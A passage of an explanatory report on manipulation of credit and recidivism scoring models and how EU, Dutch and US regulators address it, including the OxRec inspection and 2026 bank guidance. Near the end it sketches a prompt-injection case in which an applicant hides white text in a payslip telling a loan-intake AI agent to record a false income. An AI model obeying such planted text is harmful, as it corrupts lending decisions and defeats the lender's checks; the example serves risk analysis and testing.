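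The app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either an ordinary LASSO rule or one that anticipated manipulation, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. According to the study's online appendix (2026), people who saw the rule got the formula in plain words, such as 5 shillings more for every ten calls made, and sliders to work out their earnings.

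The ordinary rule for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 for each call made. With the estimated costs, the formula above predicts about 11 fewer texts (0.395 ÷ 0.035) but only 1.3 more calls (0.625 ÷ 0.48). The anticipating rule cut the weight on texts sent by nearly three-quarters but kept most of the weight on calls.

The table shows the typical gap, across all the traits, between what the app paid and what it should have paid.

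| Condition | Ordinary rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The anticipating rule was slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate, and 11% better when people knew the rule. The 11% improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but the difference for income alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The researchers' model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, which was far higher than the actual error.

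This is rare evidence from real people with money at stake, but the experiment was quite different from a loan decision. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and each rule used at most three behaviours. Participants also actually sent fewer texts, so their records were accurate, like those of the applicant who borrows a relative's savings for a week. Typing a false number involves different effort and risks.

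A lender can't realistically pay its customers to cheat to measure those costs, so Björkegren and colleagues tried asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, rules based on the guesses still did substantially better than the ordinary rule for one of two traits and about the same for the other.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

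Raising the cut-off keeps out people who inflate their scores, but honest borrowers have to clear it too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Dragan and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the effort or money deserving people must spend to get the right decision. It proves that, in its model, any gain to the institution from guarding against strategic behaviour increases this burden, and that the harm can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups that differ in how hard it is for them to change their records, and finds that the group for whom it is harder does worse.

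In a small example, a lender wants to approve everyone with a true score of 60 or more, and approval is worth 500 to each applicant. People can raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, for instance by paying to share someone else's credit account. Raising a score by one point costs 50 in group A, whose members have well-off relatives to ask, and 100 in group B. Each group has 30 applicants, one at each whole-number score from 50 to 79, so 20 in each group are good risks.

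| Published cut-off | Bad risks approved (A / B) | Good risks refused (A / B) | Cost for all good risks to reach the cut-off (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 65 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 750 / 1,500 |
| 70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 2,750 / 5,500 |

At a cut-off of 70, the lender makes no bad loans. But a member of group B with a true score of 62 would have to spend 800 to gain 500 and so gives up, while an equally safe borrower in group A spends 400 and gets the loan. At 67, the lender would approve three bad risks from group A and refuse two good ones from group B. If the lender loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan, it will still prefer 70.

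The result depends on honest and dishonest applicants finding it equally hard to gain a point. Verification can separate them, because someone who earns 3,000 and has a payslip can show it without extra effort. That is a good reason to try verification before raising the cut-off, although it puts people without payslips in the position of group B. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, reports that several digital lenders took the blunter step of restricting lending after people gamed their systems.

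### Secrecy and the explanation of refusals

Keeping a decision rule secret can limit manipulation, at least for a while. When Kenyan participants did not know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that reduced their pay, but when they knew it, 75% were in the direction that raised it. Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a more costly case from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

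However, people can often work out a secret rule by testing it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who studied an African phone lender for several months with 30 SIM cards, learned how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy protects least against people who can submit many records and see the results, as the European loan officers could.

Disclosing the rule also increased error less when the rule was designed to account for manipulation. Such a rule, when disclosed, had only 9% more error than an ordinary rule kept secret. This weakens the case for secrecy, though the extra error may still matter to a lender with thin margins.

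A lender can also explain a refusal without publishing its formula. The most helpful explanation tells the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, which is also what an attack program looks for. Telling an applicant that an income of 3,856 would have been enough encourages lying if nobody checks incomes. It is much safer to say that one fewer credit inquiry would have led to approval, because the credit bureau keeps that count and the applicant can lower it by waiting. So a lender can be precise about fields it verifies and give only the general reason for the rest, such as debt payments that are too high for the stated income.

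European data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Besides being fairer, giving this information can help find errors, because refused applicants know things about their records that the lender does not. If a clerk has typed debts of 23,000 instead of 2,300, the applicant can spot the mistake, but only after learning that the debts were the reason for the refusal.

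## European law on high-risk systems and the Dutch inspection of a recidivism score

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further than a right to an explanation. It will oblige suppliers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to make those systems resist manipulation, including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) describe two ways a system can become high-risk in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Alternatively, it may serve a use listed in the Act's Annex III and pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for both groups, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters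 Into Force* (2026).

| System | Route | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| A model that scores a person's creditworthiness | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| A model that helps law enforcement estimate whether someone will reoffend | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| A model that sorts emergency patients by urgency | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

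A supplier can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as credit and reoffending scores do. The lending entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the card-fraud models that Melo et al. and Cartella et al. attacked would not be high-risk under that entry, although a lender's model for predicting default would be.

Article 15 contains the rules on manipulation and binds the provider. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

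### Two kinds of resilience in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The Act uses "robustness" for resistance to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, and treats resistance to deliberate attack as cybersecurity. If a loan applicant's age is recorded as 46 instead of 64, the lender has a robustness problem if a clerk mistyped it and a cybersecurity problem if a forger entered it to get the loan, even though the model receives the same record. Researchers use the word differently, so a tester who reports robust accuracy is reporting on what the Act calls cybersecurity.

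Nolte and colleagues trace this split to the European Commission's first draft of the Act. The ethics guidelines behind that draft treated attacks as a matter of robustness, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) still does.

A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors, but its protection against attacks need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the duty is stricter for accidents because providers have more control over them. This makes sense for a server failure but less for a loan application, because a lender has little more control over an applicant's honest mistake than over a lie, and checking the same payslip would reveal either.

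The Act does not set a minimum robust accuracy. The provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may accept some remaining risk. The provider also chooses how to measure accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one measure than another. For example, one of the loan models that Simonetto and colleagues retrained rose in overall accuracy although it missed most of the unpaid loans.

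The duty applies to the whole system, but most research tests only the model. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component separately, including databases, user interfaces and the software that prepares the inputs. For a lender, these components would include the application form and the program that calculates the debt ratio.

The Act is less clear about checks carried out by a person. The rules on accidental errors require "technical and organisational measures", but those on attacks mention only technical solutions. Phoning an applicant's employer to check their income is an organisational measure, so a provider might not be able to count it towards the cybersecurity requirement. However, deployers must take both kinds of measure to follow the provider's instructions for use. A provider whose model is safe only with this check should therefore include it in those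 instructions.

### Whether a liar is an "unauthorised third party"

The rule on attacks concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This wording fits a hacker well, but it fits an applicant who lies less well and barely fits a dishonest loan officer.

An applicant seems to be a "third party", because they belong to neither the bank nor its software supplier. Whether they are "unauthorised" is less clear, because the bank invites them to fill in the form. The more sensible reading is that this invitation authorises only true answers, although a bank could argue that it covers anyone who uses the form as intended, whatever they enter. The same article lists inputs designed to make a model err among the attacks that a provider must address where appropriate. If permission to apply also covered false entries,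 that requirement would protect a lender against almost no applicants.

The applicant must also exploit a vulnerability. The Act singles out "AI-specific vulnerabilities", and Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness counts as one if it would disappear when a rule written by people replaced the AI model. In the invented loan example, an applicant who earned 3,000 got approved by claiming 3,856. The same lie would also get past a written limit on the ratio of debt payments to income, so this weakness is not specific to AI. A boosted-tree model that rejects an income of 3,000 but approves 2,850 has an AI-specific weakness, because no sensible underwriter would write such a rule.

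Under this test, the Act's special provisions would cover the strange manipulation but not an ordinary one like overstating an income. The overstatement might still exploit a more general vulnerability of the system, such as a missing payslip check. No court has decided whether a lender breached Article 15, because the duties do not apply yet.

A loan officer works for the deployer and needs access to the system to do the job. The officers who changed a customer's debts from €23,000 to €10,000 had no authority to enter false figures, but this does not make them third parties. A broker or an outside appraiser fits that description better. The doctors who falsely reported dialysis raise the same difficulty as the loan officers, since they worked for the hospitals that were supposed to report truthfully.

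Other parts of the Act may help against manipulation by insiders. The robustness rule covers inconsistencies that arise when people interact with a system. A debt figure that keeps changing within minutes is inconsistent in the ordinary sense, although Nolte and colleagues limit this rule to unintentional causes. High-risk systems must also keep logs and have a process for managing risks. A log of every trial would have exposed the loan officers. A tester should therefore include loan officers in the threat model even if a lawyer concludes that the rule on attacks does not cover them.

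### The draft cybersecurity standard

Most providers will probably use technical standards for more precise instructions. Once the Commission approves a standard for this purpose, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the Act by 30 April 2025.

The cybersecurity standard is late. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), draft prEN 18282, entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies could comment on it, on 7 May 2026. In June 2026 its listing gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. According to its cover, the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. If the standard is published on that date, providers of listed systems will have less than 11 months to apply it before their duties start.

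Under the draft, a provider must identify the circumstances in which a system operates, then its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. The draft sets separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks (which extract information about the model or its data) and flaws in the model. The provider must then test the system and document the work.

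The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and what the attacker knows. These subjects overlap with the test specification in earlier sections. Feature constraints, attack budgets and mutable features do not appear in the headings, though they may appear in the text below.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and it has a section on acceptance criteria. The free preview shows only that section's heading, so it is unclear whether the draft sets a numerical pass mark. A single mark for all systems seems unlikely, because the section takes up less than a page in a draft that covers every kind of high-risk system, and providers may use alternative measures if they can justify them. A pass mark would also mean little without a stated attack budget.

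CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" and illustrate it with noise in an image. Cutting a customer's recorded debts by €13,000 is not small, so a tester who followed this definition literally would leave out one of the best-documented manipulations in lending. The definition of model evasion is more useful because it covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the alteration. The definition of data poisoning includes data that a system uses while producing an answer, so it would cover tampering with the labelled examples of a tabular foundation model.

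The draft repeats the phrase "unauthorized third parties", which leaves the position of the loan officer as unclear as before.

### How Dutch inspectors examined OxRec

Dutch inspectors examined a risk score called OxRec before the start of the Act's duties. OxRec estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. It uses 13 facts, including age, sex, employment, income, earlier violence and drug misuse. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. The three Dutch probation organisations used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, mainly to advise prosecutors and courts.

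The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). From January to October 2025, inspectors read the research behind the score, the design documents, the training material and the program's source code. They also obtained figures on its use and interviewed managers, technical staff and five probation workers.

By comparing the code with the published formula, they found three defects that had been there since 2018:

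1. The program used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round.
2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there.
3. In the prediction of general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

For people with short sentences, the first two errors cancelled each other out. The program wrongly classified them as non-prisoners and then, because of the swap, gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Correcting the swap but not the six-month rule would have created a new error for this group.

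The error in the drug weight looks small, but it can change a category. OxRec comes from a Cox regression, a statistical method for predicting whether and when something will happen. A standard model of this kind adds up the weights of a person's answers to get a sum s, and then calculates

risk = 1 − S^exp(s)

S is the share of people with a sum s of zero who would not reoffend in the period. Reducing s by 0.059 lowers a risk of 31% to 29.5%, so a drug user who should be in the medium category gets a low score.

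The inspectors also criticised how the probation organisations had adapted the score. Researchers had fitted it to 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch organisations used it on suspects and on people who had never been in prison, and defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. The Swedish version counted a person as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. In a test on Dutch data before the launch, the score ranked a person who reoffended as higher risk than one who did not 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden.

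The original score had two more inputs, migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, which underestimated the risk for people who had one. According to the Inspectorate, removing an input properly requires fitting the whole model again, because each weight depends on the others.

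### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of these problems, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one they calculated the risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| Category from the Dutch software | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
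| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the combinations of answers ended up in the wrong category for general reoffending. The share of people put in the wrong category may differ, because each combination counts once, whether it describes thousands of suspects or none. Applying the 21% figure to 43,500 uses a year would give about 9,100 wrong categories, but the true number could be much higher or lower. Running the answers from past cases through both the faulty and corrected programs would show how many real scores the defects had changed.

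The 21% also combines the effects of the software defects and the two missing inputs. The justice ministry's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes all of it to the defects, but correcting the code would leave some of the difference. The comparison also uses a version of the score that includes migration background, which the probation organisations had left out because using it would conflict with the Dutch constitution's ban on discrimination. The Inspectorate's "correct" category is therefore sometimes one the organisations could not lawfully have used.

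### A robustness chapter without an attacker

The Inspectorate's chapter on technical robustness covers the quality of the predictions, the software and the definitions, but reports no test of deliberate manipulation. In the Act's terms, the inspectors examined OxRec's accuracy and robustness but not its resistance to attack. They found that the program made calculation errors even when the answers were true, but their findings do not show how easily a false answer would change the result.

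Inspectors could answer that question by extending the same simulation. They already have a list of all possible records. For each one, they could change only the answers that a suspect or probation worker could plausibly falsify, and count how often the category changed. The count would be exact because the list is complete, but they would still need to weight it by how common each record is.

Some answers seem easier to falsify than others. According to the ministry, probation workers collect official records and talk to the suspect and people around them. The records can confirm an earlier conviction, but a suspect may be the main source on alcohol use. The formula is public, so a suspect's lawyer could calculate which answers matter. Probation workers see the resulting percentage but not the weights.

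A false answer could well affect the advice. In 78% of cases the probation worker's final judgement agreed with OxRec, and the software displayed the score immediately before the worker entered that judgement. A training podcast told staff that their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss. Some workers told the inspectors that the score could decide a doubtful case. The 78% agreement does not prove that workers copied the score, because they might have reached the same conclusions without it.

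### The pause and the promised repairs

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In its letter, the ministry does not mention a correction to the six-month rule, but it promises a full check of the software before OxRec is used again. Until then, probation workers are to assess the risk themselves, with colleagues reviewing their work.

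In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), Struijs, a member of parliament, asked why the organisations had not stopped earlier and whether the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, would investigate the consequences. Van Bruggen answered on 4 March that staff had needed time to prepare new working methods. Van Bruggen could not establish whether the defects had led to different advice, because nobody can reconstruct a past human judgement. It is still possible to recalculate the scores and find the people whose category was wrong. Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament on the repairs in autumn 2026.

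### Whether a simple score is AI

The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system because law enforcement uses it to estimate who will reoffend. The EU AI Act bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling, but OxRec is not banned because a probation worker makes the final assessment. The Inspectorate says most of the duties must be met by 2 August 2030, since the system was already in use. It wrote this before the July 2026 amendment, so the probation organisations should check the date against the amended Act.

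The organisations had replied that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. That argument is weak because, as Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, under the Act's definition an AI system *may* adapt after deployment but does not have to, and most machine-learning systems now in use do not.

A more serious dispute is whether OxRec can infer, which means working out from an input how to produce an output. Even a pocket calculator turns inputs into outputs, so the Act's recitals require more than basic data processing. The Inspectorate argues that OxRec meets this requirement because, as in supervised machine learning, an algorithm learned its weights from the records of prisoners whose later behaviour was known.

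The argument against classing OxRec as AI is that in a Cox regression, a researcher decides which facts count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn that young people with many convictions form a separate group without a researcher specifying it. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the label depends at least partly on who uses the method and for what. OxRec predicts what individuals will do, and the Act gives predictions as an example of an AI system's output.

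They still consider a narrower reading defensible. The Commission favours a broad reading in its guidelines, but these are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

The Inspectorate's decision that three other scores were not AI is harder to defend. Probation workers use STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and each score adds up whole points for a series of answers. The Inspectorate found no defects in the software's scoring of these three and decided that they were not AI because people had devised the arithmetic. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this, because the exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for programs such as a database search for last month's customers, whereas these scores come from statistical research on reoffending.

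A false answer can change a person's category under either kind of score. If the Inspectorate is right, the AI Act would require protection against such manipulation for OxRec but not for the other three. Similarly, the Act could cover a lender's logistic regression but not a scorecard whose points its managers chose. Rounding the regression's fitted weights to whole points should not exempt it, because Nolte and colleagues count rules that a computer has inferred from data as AI.

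Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with effects on education, finance and medicine that legislators probably did not intend. A narrow one, they add, could exclude scores that influence whether a person goes to prison. For resisting manipulation, the broad definition seems better, because how easily someone can falsify an answer does not depend on how a researcher chose its weight in the score.

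### Challenging a score in an American court

In the United States, no federal regulator approves a reoffending score before courts use it, so defence lawyers often have to find its weaknesses. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for the defence to test software that prosecutors use as evidence, such as programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. It adapts methods from research on robust machine learning to test a program on the kinds of case most relevant to the client, where good average accuracy may hide errors.

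The same approach could work for a pretrial score. If the manual leaves employment undefined, the lawyer could calculate the score with each answer and show the judge whether the recommendation changes. The lawyer would need the formula and the client's completed form. In San Francisco, the public defender's office had saved such forms, which made the study of overbooking possible.

The defence lawyer may not get the formula behind a proprietary score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the developer kept its weighting secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. Such warnings caution the judge, but they do not help the defence find a wrong input or show how much it affected the score.

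In August 2025, US federal rule-makers published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. This could help a defendant challenge DNA software at trial. It would do little about reoffending scores, because judges use them in bail hearings and sentencing, where the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply.

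## What bank supervisors ask about lending models

Bank examiners can ask to see a lending model and its records and to speak to the people who built it, whereas a defence lawyer may have to fight for access to a risk score. In the United States, three federal agencies share this work with the states: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance that had shaped how banks checked their models for 15 years. The new guidance does not mention manipulated inputs, but a manipulation test would fit into the checks it describes.

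### How a bank validates a lending model

Model validation is a bank's check that a model performs as expected and that its users know its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime.

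Validators assess conceptual soundness by reviewing the model's design, including the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. In a logistic regression, they can check whether each weight has a sensible sign and size. They cannot read hundreds of boosted trees this way, so they may instead measure how much each field contributes to the score, or compare the model with another one.

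Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a lender approves 2,000 loans with an average predicted default rate of 8%, or 160 defaults. If 230 borrowers default, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the lender would have to adjust the model, refit it or build a new one.

Monitoring continues these checks while the model is in use and adds checks for changes in customers, products or the economy. It could have shown the lender that the subprime model Rajan and colleagues studied predicted far too few defaults, but only after borrowers had stopped paying.

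The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. The guidance does not require a separate validation department, because the agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than how the bank is organised. Internal audit then checks whether the whole process works, without repeating the validation.

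The amount of checking depends on what the bank uses the model for and how much money is at stake. A model that decides most of a bank's consumer loans should get a more thorough review than one that chooses who receives a marketing letter.

### Where a manipulation test would fit

Ordinary outcomes analysis can easily miss manipulation. Suppose loan officers entered false figures for 100 of the 2,000 loans, and those borrowers defaulted at a rate of 16% instead of the predicted 8%. The last column of the table shows the extra defaults divided by the standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)), which measures how much the number of defaults would vary by chance.

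| Loans | Number | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Extra defaults ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approved loans | 2,000 | 160 | 168 | 0.7 |
| Loans with false figures | 100 | 8 | 16 | 2.9 |

Eight extra defaults look like bad luck across all the loans, but they are hard to explain by chance among the 100 falsified ones. The lender does not know which loans were falsified. If its systems keep every trial, though, it can look separately at applications that officers entered three or more times, as Berg and colleagues did.

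The first row could look even better if officers had been falsifying figures for years. The model would then have been trained on falsified records, so its predictions would already include the extra defaults and the overall gap would disappear.

A bank can test robustness without waiting for loans to default, so the test can be part of the review of conceptual soundness, before the bank makes any loans with the model. A validator could also compare the model with a second one that ignores everything the applicant or officer types in. If the main model puts an applicant's chance of default at 15% and the second puts it at 35%, the application may have been approved because of the typed-in figures, and the lender could check that file first.

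A lender could monitor how many applications fall just inside the approval threshold. If it rejects anyone with a default probability of 20% or more, and the share of applications between 19% and 20% suddenly doubles, someone may be adjusting figures until applications pass. A change in the mix of customers could have the same effect, so the increase justifies inspecting the files but doesn't prove fraud.

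The validators' influence would matter more than usual, because the best remedy for falsely stated income is often a payslip check or a different bonus scheme, neither of which is part of the model. A validator who can send the model back to its developers but has no say over how branches take applications may find the problem without being able to fix it.

Many lenders buy their models, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method. A lender then can't run gradient attacks on the model itself, but it can still run a genetic search, which needs only the model's scores. MOEVA, one such search, usually needs about 10,000 scores per record, so testing 500 loans would take about five million. At one cent per score, this would cost $50,000, and the lender might do better to have the vendor run the search while the lender's validators watch.

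The guidance's definition of a model also affects what such a test should cover. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The program that divides debt by income and the screen on which an officer re-enters a rejected application would probably both fall outside it. A validator who kept strictly to the definition could therefore miss the place where the manipulation happens. However, the agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover tools that the guidance leaves out.

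Supervisors also advise banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. A false income might lead one model to approve a loan, another to lower its interest rate, a third to raise the credit limit and a fourth to reduce the money the bank sets aside for losses. Testing the four models separately could make each error look small.

### What the agencies changed in April 2026

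The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaces the main guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the agency's model risk handbook for examiners and the 1997 bulletin "Credit Scoring Models: Examination Guidance". The new guidance applies to models in general and does not mention credit scoring.

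The new guidance is also narrower than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The earlier version had no size threshold, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). The agencies expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complicated models. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

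The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, including logistic regression and boosted trees. It probably also covers tabular foundation models, because they classify records, but the agencies do not define "generative".

The full text does not mention manipulated inputs, fraud, or adversarial, stress or sensitivity tests. Its closest passage is a list of possible tests that includes "a critical assessment of data quality, relevance, and inputs". The text also names input quality as one source of a model's risk and suggests analysing outliers. A validator could use any of these passages to justify a manipulation test, but an examiner would find it harder to use them to demand one, because the list describes what testing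 *may* include.

The agencies also state that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote makes an exception for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If officers at a large bank were entering false debts on thousands of applications and the bank did nothing, examiners could probably still act, but they would have to show that the practice was unsafe. Showing that the bank had never run a test would not be enough.

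### What examiners have been asking

In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information (a public call for comments) on model risk and banks' use of AI. CNA's 12 June news report, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned. The agencies had probably not issued it by mid-November, because a law firm's review of recent regulatory steps at that time, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), did not mention it.

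A new joint request for information would give researchers and banks a chance to propose that validators test for manipulation. There is a precedent from 2021, when the CFPB and four other agencies asked about governance, risk management and controls in their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The FDIC has since published a separate request, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it concerns how the agency examines banks' information technology, including matters such as ransomware and software vulnerabilities.

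In a June report carried by CNA, Reuters cited anonymous sources as saying that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. They also asked about vendors, the protection of client data and "kill switches" for turning a system off. By October the questions had moved towards autonomous agents, Chinese-developed models and defence against hackers, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack.

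None of the reported questions is about false entries in a loan application. The reports rely on a few people's accounts of private meetings, so examiners may have raised the subject without journalists hearing of it. According to CNA, a central concern was that AI systems might do or access more than they are meant to. Controls on what a system does or accesses would not detect a false income figure, because a lending model that scores one is still working within its limits.

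### AI agents that take loan applications

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess AI. The title uses the federal government's new name for AI and does not imply that the systems are smarter than people. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but the OCC (2026) says in a footnote that it applies more to generative and agentic systems and that the April principles still apply to other models.

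Steptoe reports that, for these newer systems, the framework covers prompt injection, a form of manipulation in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. An OCC report summarised in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* also lists data poisoning among the challenges of generative and agentic AI. The OCC therefore warns about manipulation of systems that banks have only begun to use for lending, but the April guidance has no such warning about scorecards and regressions, where the evidence of manipulation is strongest.

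A lender could easily use both kinds of system on the same application, with an AI agent reading an uploaded payslip and entering the income in the record, and boosted trees then calculating the score. An applicant who earns 3,000 could add a line in white text telling the agent to enter 3,900. If the agent followed this instruction, it would put a false income in the record, and the trees would process it like any other figure. The November framework would be relevant to the agent and the April guidance to the trees. If a bank assigned the two systems to separate teams, neither team might test the whole path from the payslip to the decision.

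Parts of the framework would be useful for older models too. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The 100 falsified loans in the earlier example are such events, and an average hides them. Examiners are likely to pay closer attention to credit decisions made in real time, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. This would make sense for manipulation too, because an applicant who gets an instant answer can change a figure and try again.

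The framework imposes no duties on banks. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026). Departing from the framework would not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice to correct a problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

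State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide to inspecting AI for state examiners. It gives them questions to ask, documents to request and risk levels to assign (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The table compares the two federal documents with the EU's AI Act.

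| Document | Does it name manipulation? | Does it expect a test? | Does it set a method or pass mark? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, April 2026 | No | It expects banks to test models, but does not mention manipulation tests | No | No, but agencies can act against unsafe practices |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Yes, for AI agents | Testing is one of 16 topics, and the amount depends on how much the use matters | It sets no fixed controls for any level of risk | No |
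| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, including data poisoning and adversarial examples | It requires protection against attacks, and a draft standard adds testing | The Act sets no minimum score | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

A bank that lends in both Europe and the United States could therefore be legally required to protect its European credit model against adversarial examples, while the American guidance for an identical model would not mention them. The bank might still run the same test on both models, since most of the work is listing the fields and constraints.

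### Whether supervisors should prescribe a test

The agencies have some evidence that detailed guidance can backfire. When they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors, they said banks had often read it as a set of requirements and some had applied the same heavy oversight to every supplier, whatever the risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. A prescribed manipulation test could similarly make a lender that gets every income from the tax office spend as much on testing for false incomes as one that accepts whatever the applicant types.

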